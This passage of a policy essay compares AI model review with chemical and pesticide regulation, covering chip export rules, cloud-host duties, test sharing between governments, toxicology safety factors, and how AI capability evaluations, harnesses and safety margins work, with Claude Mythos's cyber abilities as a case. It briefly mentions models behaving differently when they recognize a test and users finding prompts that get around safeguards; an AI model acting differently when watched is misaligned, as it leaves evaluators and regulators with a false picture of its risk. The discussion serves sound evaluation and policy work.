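Chips are physical goods, so governments can control them at a border much as they control chemicals. The United States has long restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data center in another country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, limits such rentals. Exporters of advanced chips now need a license if they know that a data center in any country will use the chips to provide significant computing power to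 companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

The rule handles changed uses better than the EPA's PFAS rule did in the Inhance case. If a data center later takes on a large Chinese customer, it needs a license at that point. Data centers that had such customers before the rule came out must get a license within 90 days. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau thinks buyers are too likely to pass them on, but it exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions.

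Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For ordinary 16-bit training, that works out at 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 750 of the chips that s1's developers used. A company renting just under the limit could reach the American bills' threshold in

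10^26 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or a little over four years, even if the chips always ran at full speed. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which 750 similar chips could supply in about five months. The same chips would have room for almost 20 copies of Kimi. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to very large training runs and a much weaker one to efficient training or to the use of existing models.

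If the rule slows Chinese developers, it will widen the 93-day gap and make an American review more useful. But they can offset some of the loss with Chinese chips, chips they already own, and distillation. American policy has not been consistently strict. In January the same agency set terms for licensing some chip exports to China itself, including limits on volume and checks on remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

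A Chinese company that gets the chips does not have to test its model, so none of this is a safety review. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a license requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The requirement did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in the November rule.

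### Duties for cloud companies and model hosts

S.5616, the lapsed U.S. Senate bill, would have required chip sellers and cloud companies to check their foreign customers, record each one's name, location, internet address and real owners, and report those who might threaten national security. Owners of very large data centers would also have had to report the centers' locations. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed.

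These checks could help find a secret training run, but they would do less to prevent misuse of a downloaded model, partly because an American criminal renting an American server would not count as a foreign customer. A cloud company that offers Kimi as a ready-made service could instead have a duty to run misuse filters on it, as a developer does with a hosted model. Applying the same duty to every rented server would be much more intrusive, because the cloud company would have to inspect its customers' private work.

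A requirement like TSCA's import certificate might work for websites where people download models. Before hosting a large model's weights, the site would need a statement from the developer that the model had passed the required tests or that the law did not cover it. A website could check for this statement easily, much as a customs officer checks for a certificate. A developer could still post the weights on a foreign site or share them peer to peer. The requirement would mainly stop careless releases and keep untested models away from ordinary users, who tend to use well-known sites.

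S.5616 treated an open release as deployment. It covered a foreign general-purpose model if the model was above the compute threshold and people in the United States could use it. Whether Kimi would have qualified depends on how much compute was used to train it. The bill allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, but these would be difficult to collect from a company with no staff or property in the country, so the EU's requirement for a local representative is worth copying.

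### Sharing tests between governments

If five governments each held a model for 30 days, one after another, the developer would wait five months instead of the one month it would wait if they all accepted the same set of tests. For AI, this saving in time would probably matter more than the saving in laboratory costs that the OECD calculated for chemicals.

Governments have started to cooperate but are a long way from that. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. Later exercises covered other languages and, in July 2025, agents. The testers also studied how testing choices, such as how many attempts a model gets, affected the results. In December 2025 the network was renamed to refer to measurement and evaluation instead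 of safety.

This is useful groundwork for common test guidelines. But none of these exercises obliged a government to accept another's results, and the network had no counterpart to the OECD evaluations of national inspectors. China, where Kimi comes from, was not a founding member. A full system would also need a way for governments to share dangerous test questions without publishing them, a problem the OECD does not face with skin-irritation tests.

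### Whether review drives developers abroad

Opponents of national review argue that it moves research and development to countries with weaker rules. The American Chemistry Council makes this complaint about research on new chemicals, though it has an interest in faster reviews. AI companies have avoided some markets. In 2024 Meta denied EU users new versions of Llama that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. That decision limited where Meta offered a product but did not involve moving a laboratory.

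Moving abroad would not help a developer much under a law like S.5616, because its conditions included access by users in the United States but not the developer's location. Losing customers is a more serious worry. Kimi costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison, and its scores are close. If an American model is three months late, some customers will choose Kimi and may stay with it, so more of the industry's income and later research will go to China even if no American company moves.

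Supporters of review can point to REACH. Chemical makers around the world supply test data to European regulators, often through EU-based agents called "only representatives", because they want to sell in Europe. South Korea and Turkey passed similar laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect".

The pesticide trade suggests that market access spreads tests much better than it spreads bans. Companies accepted Europe's data requirements because they could use the same studies elsewhere, but they kept selling products banned in Europe wherever else the law allowed. BASF alone planned to export 33,600 tonnes of them in 2024, moving the risk abroad while keeping production in Europe. Europe also has some influence through its limits on residues in imported food. It has passed a law against all but tiny traces of two insecticides that harm bees, which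 gives Brazilian farmers who sell to Europe a reason not to spray them.

A government could use access to its market for hosted AI models to influence open-weight releases. A foreign developer that wanted to sell a hosted service there would have to test its models before publishing their weights anywhere. Moonshot lists its prices in dollars and presumably wants foreign customers, so it might agree, particularly if one test gave it access to the American, European and Japanese markets. A developer content with its home market could ignore the rule, and its weights would still be available everywhere.

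## Measuring toxicity and measuring capability

Governments would gain little from persuading Moonshot to test Kimi unless the results showed how dangerous the model was. Toxicologists have a routine way to turn the results of a rat study into an exposure limit for people. The method is crude and has let harmful chemicals through, but regulators know roughly what the limit means. AI testers have plenty of scores but no comparable routine for working out from them how dangerous a model is.

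### From rats to a limit

To find out how much of a new weedkiller people can safely swallow, a laboratory might divide 80 rats into four groups of 20. One group gets ordinary food. The other three get food with enough weedkiller to give them 1, 10 or 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day. After 90 days, technicians test the rats' blood and examine their organs. They might find liver damage in many of the rats on 100 mg, but no difference between the rats on 1 or 10 mg and those on ordinary food.

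Toxicologists call 10 mg per kg the *NOAEL*, the "no observed adverse effect level", because it is the highest dose at which they saw no harm. They then divide it by *uncertainty factors*, usually 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

10 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.1 mg per kg a day.

The limit for a child weighing 20 kg is therefore 2 mg a day. If the regulator expects children to get 3 mg from their food, the company has to reduce the residues, perhaps by making farmers wait longer between spraying and harvest.

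Two FDA scientists, Lehman and Fitzhugh, proposed the hundredfold margin in 1954, largely as a rule of thumb. Regulators can add further factors. For residues in food, American pesticide law adds another factor of ten to protect children unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. In this example, the extra factor would cut the limit to 0.01 mg, giving the company a good reason to run any missing studies on young animals.

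The NOAEL depends heavily on the design of the study. It has to be one of the doses the laboratory chose, so the weedkiller might start to cause harm at 12 mg or at 90. A small study can also make a chemical look safer than it is. If none of 20 rats falls ill, the true rate of illness at that dose could still be as high as 14%. Many toxicologists therefore prefer the *benchmark dose*. They fit a curve to the results from all the groups, estimate the dose that would harm, say, 10% of the animals, and use the low end of the estimate's range. A smaller study gives a wider range and so a stricter limit, which discourages companies from using too few rats.

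(For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, regulators usually assume that no dose is completely safe, and estimate the risk at low doses instead.)

### What the limit misses

A harm that affects one person in 10,000 can matter a great deal if millions of people eat a treated crop. A laboratory would need about 30,000 rats at each dose to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

The limit also covers only one chemical at a time. Someone who gets half the limit of each of six weedkillers that all damage the liver in the same way has had three times a safe amount. The EPA adds up exposure to some groups of pesticides that work alike, but it cannot do this for mixtures that nobody has identified.

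The tests can also miss a harm because nobody looked for it. DCPA is a weedkiller that American farmers began using on broccoli, cabbage and onions in the late 1950s. The EPA re-examined it in 1998 and allowed it to stay on the market. In 2013 the agency asked the manufacturer, AMVAC, for a study of how DCPA affected the thyroid glands of unborn rats, which the earlier tests had not properly covered. The study arrived in 2022, years late. It showed changes in the fetuses' thyroid hormones, and in people such changes can lead to low birth weight and lower IQ. The EPA estimated that some pregnant workers were getting four to 20 times as much DCPA as was safe for their babies. In August 2024 it suspended DCPA immediately, using an emergency power it had not used in almost 40 years.

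DCPA had passed review with the usual safety factors in place. Dividing by 100 allows for people being more sensitive than rats to the harms that the tests found, but it cannot be relied on to cover harms that the tests missed.

### How a capability evaluation works

To find out whether an AI model can break into a company's network, testers can build an imitation network with realistic weaknesses and divide the attack into steps. They choose a version of the model, write its instructions, give it tools for running code, and limit how much computation it can use. Then they let it work alone and count the steps it completes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these tests, which it calls cyber ranges.

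Testers call the software around the model a *harness*. It controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains.

An evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's capability, but not an upper bound. If a model fails to get through a test network, the testers know only that this version failed with the tools, instructions and budget they gave it. Someone with a better harness may succeed later. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

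Small tests give imprecise results even for what they do measure. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested 14 models on 25 hard engineering problems. A model that solved 23 of them could have had a true success rate from 75% to 98%, so the test could not rank the seven best models.

### One model in two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. It shows clearly how much a harness can matter, though it does not measure danger. The ARC Prize Foundation runs some models in two harnesses without changing their weights. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories.

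| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists the 100% score, which no model had reached before.

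An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved even more. It scored 7.8% in the official setup in July. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) let the model keep its reasoning and compress its history. In the same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised the model's score on the public games from 13% to 95%. Their harness made the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They also used more reasoning to rerun the games that had gone badly, and kept the better score. Within weeks, these results showed that the first score was far below the model's limit.

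According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the way to compare models fairly. A standard setup makes sense for someone deciding which model is better. But a safety reviewer needs to know the worst a customer could get a model to do, and customers don't have to use the standard setup. The reviewer should use the best harness available and pay outsiders to try to beat it.

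### One success or every time

A model's score also depends on how many tries it gets. If it has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in 16 tries is

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81%.

Developers and testers do not agree on how many tries to give a model. In the appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some hacking tests give the model one try, and others count success within 8, 12 or 16 tries. The same model could therefore look weak on one test and dangerous on another of equal difficulty.

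An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so most kinds of misuse are best measured by whether a model succeeds at least once in many tries. This measure is wrong for a model that advises patients, or for a filter that has to block every request for help with a pathogen.

Being right every time is much harder than being right once. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes fall at random, its chance of getting the same question right five times in a row is

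0.97^5 ≈ 86%.

If it instead fails the same 3% of questions every time, the figure stays at 97%. Testers can tell these cases apart only by repeating the questions.

A single-try score can therefore lead people who depend on a model to overestimate its reliability, and people worried about misuse to underestimate its danger.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that Anthropic limited the model to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, because of the risks of broad access. Those companies could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, with up to $100 million in free usage.

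Outsiders found the announcement hard to judge. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who complained that nobody else could evaluate the model and that it was unclear how much people had helped it. Wiblin, who had earlier made an alarmed video about the model, put the odds that its cyber capabilities had been overstated at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

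AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called Mythos a step up from earlier models and reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. But the simulated networks used in the tests were poorly defended, and the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and separated two abilities that the debate had tended to mix up. One is *exploit development*, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch combined about 15 hacking tests into one index, on which Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval was wide, at three to 13 months, but even the low end was a real jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

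Sceptics had argued that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch traced this partly to a mix-up over versions, because some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the older tests were also too easy to show a difference between the models.

The evidence on *vulnerability discovery*, or finding the flaws in the first place, was much less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But these companies were also spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. AISLE, a startup, reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

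The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that transfers data over the internet, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos could find there. That may be right, but software with almost no flaws left is a poor test of a tool's ability to find them, because excellent and mediocre tools would both find very little.

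Epoch concluded that Mythos's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That advantage is still useful because people have to check what the model finds.

### What a reviewer could have concluded in 90 days

A 90-day review that started with the announcement would have ended on 6 July. Epoch's analysis came out on day 65, after Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Mythos 5. A government reviewer could therefore have established by the deadline that Mythos was much better than earlier models at building attacks. A 30-day review might have missed this, because the harder tests that showed the gap most clearly came out only after the announcement. Testing the early checkpoint would have been worse, because the reviewer would have reached a confident answer about a model nobody was going to release.

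With access to the models, the reviewer could also have learned more about finding flaws than Epoch, which had only public evidence. The reviewer could have tested Mythos and an older model on 100 programs whose maintainers had found flaws but not yet announced them. Giving each model $10,000 of computation per program would have cost $2 million in total. Equal budgets would have removed the main doubt about the Glasswing figures, and the experiment might have taken a few weeks. With 100 programs, a gap much smaller than 15 percentage points could still have been due to chance. S.5616 left other frontier models out of its baseline, so the reviewer wouldn't have needed this comparison to act under the bill.

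The reviewer could not have predicted from tests how many successful attacks would follow a public release, because that depends on how many criminals would use the model, how well Anthropic could spot them and how quickly companies would install the fixes. Given the available evidence, the reviewer could reasonably have allowed release to defenders and withheld general access until the most important software had been repaired, which is close to what Anthropic did on its own. Refusing the model permanently would have been much harder to justify.

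### Doses, repeated tests and adversaries

In a rat study, the dose is the amount of chemical the rat swallows. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the amount of computation, or money, spent on a task. Testers could run a model at $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 per attempt and plot its success rate, much as a laboratory gives different doses to different groups of rats. A regulator would learn far more from the curve than from a single score.

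The curve would be less dependable than a toxicologist's, though. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, but it scored higher with reasoning off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%). The adapted setup produced much better scores than the standard one and was cheaper at every setting, the opposite of what a tester would expect from spending alone.

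Toxicity tests do not always repeat well between laboratories. Gottmann and colleagues (2001) compared pairs of rodent cancer studies for 121 chemicals and found agreement in only 57% of cases. Two AI laboratories can test identical copies of a model, so they should get very similar results if they use the same harness and run enough attempts. If each builds its own harness, their results could easily differ by 30 points. Using one standard harness would make the results comparable but would often underestimate the model's capability. A reviewer therefore needs both a fixed-protocol test that other countries can repeat and an open-ended test in which skilled testers try anything they like.

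The biggest difference between measuring toxicity and measuring capability is that the harm from a model often depends on someone trying to cause it. A solvent damages a liver to the same extent whatever anyone intends, and regulators do not set solvent limits with deliberate poisoning in mind. When one person finds a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, thousands of others may be using it the next day. A failure rate of one in 10,000 random attempts is therefore a poor guide to how often the safeguards will fail against someone who has found the right wording. Defenders also learn, which makes the eventual harm even harder to predict.

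Toxicologists' statistical methods work better for accidental harms. If a model gives bad medical advice in one in every 5,000 test conversations, and patients ask similar questions, a regulator can estimate how many patients will get bad advice.

### A safety margin for AI

An uncertainty factor for AI would be a margin below the level of ability that a regulator considers dangerous. A model would need safeguards once it came within that margin, before any test showed it had reached the dangerous level.

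Requiring safeguards at a tenth of the test score considered dangerous would not work well. That margin would cover gains like the one on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where a better harness multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by seven. But if a regulator considered a score of 80% on a hacking test dangerous, every model that scored at least 8% would need safeguards, probably including many harmless ones.

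Money is easier to divide. Suppose testers spend up to $100,000 per attempt trying to get a model to design a dangerous virus, and every attempt fails. The regulator could divide by 10 because somebody will probably build a better harness, and by 10 again because computation will get cheaper and some users will be more skilled than the testers. The regulator would then treat the model as safe only against people with less than $1,000 to spend. Many people have more than that, so the developer would need strong safeguards or a much more convincing test.

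These tenfold factors for AI would be guesses. Toxicologists can check theirs against decades of experience with rats and people, but AI testers have little comparable evidence. Researchers could start collecting it by recording, for every evaluation, how much anyone managed to improve the same model's performance over the following year.

Some developers have used safety margins. Under Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, warning tests were meant to go off while a model was still a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) short of the dangerous level. Later versions relied more on judgment. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Google DeepMind's framework also uses tests meant to flag a model before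 it reaches a critical level.

Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for tests that missed some of what a model can do, and for abilities that improve after the assessment. This is the nearest thing to an uncertainty factor in AI regulation, but the code does not give a number, and no regulator appears to have set one. Two developers could therefore apply very different margins to the same test results and both follow the code.

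Regulators could copy the extra factor for children fairly directly. If a developer gave outside testers one week instead of six, or refused to let them test the model without its safeguards, the regulator would apply a larger safety margin. The developer could reduce it by allowing better tests. Larger margins also make sense for open-weight models, because nobody can tighten the safeguards later. Any margin will restrict some models that would have done no harm, and their customers will face delays and refused requests.

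### Where AI tests have the advantage

AI tests are in some ways much easier than toxicity tests. A modern cancer study in rodents can cost well over $1 million, while ARC Prize's full runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. No animals die in AI tests, and testers who realize afterwards that they asked the wrong question can start again the next day.

AI testers also have the actual product. A toxicologist uses rats because giving people a possible poison would be wrong, and the first factor of ten allows for the difference between rats and people. An AI tester can examine the model that customers will use, with its safeguards on or off, and make as many identical copies as the test needs. If a failure happens once in 10,000 short conversations, a tester needs to run about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At one cent each, those conversations would cost $300,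 whereas testing 30,000 rats would not be feasible.

Cheap capability tests, however, quickly become too easy for new models. In June, Epoch AI could use ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, because the best models still scored well below 100%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the test could no longer show whether the next model was better. A regulator would have to keep paying people to write harder tests, whereas a 90-day rat study can stay much the same for decades.

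The advantage in speed also shrinks when the danger depends on what a person can do with the model's help. To measure that, testers have to recruit people without training in biology, give half the model and the other half only a search engine, and see how far each group gets with harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Such a trial can take months and cost as much as an animal study. A 90-day review would have time for one at most, so testers should use it on the danger that quick tests leave most uncertain.
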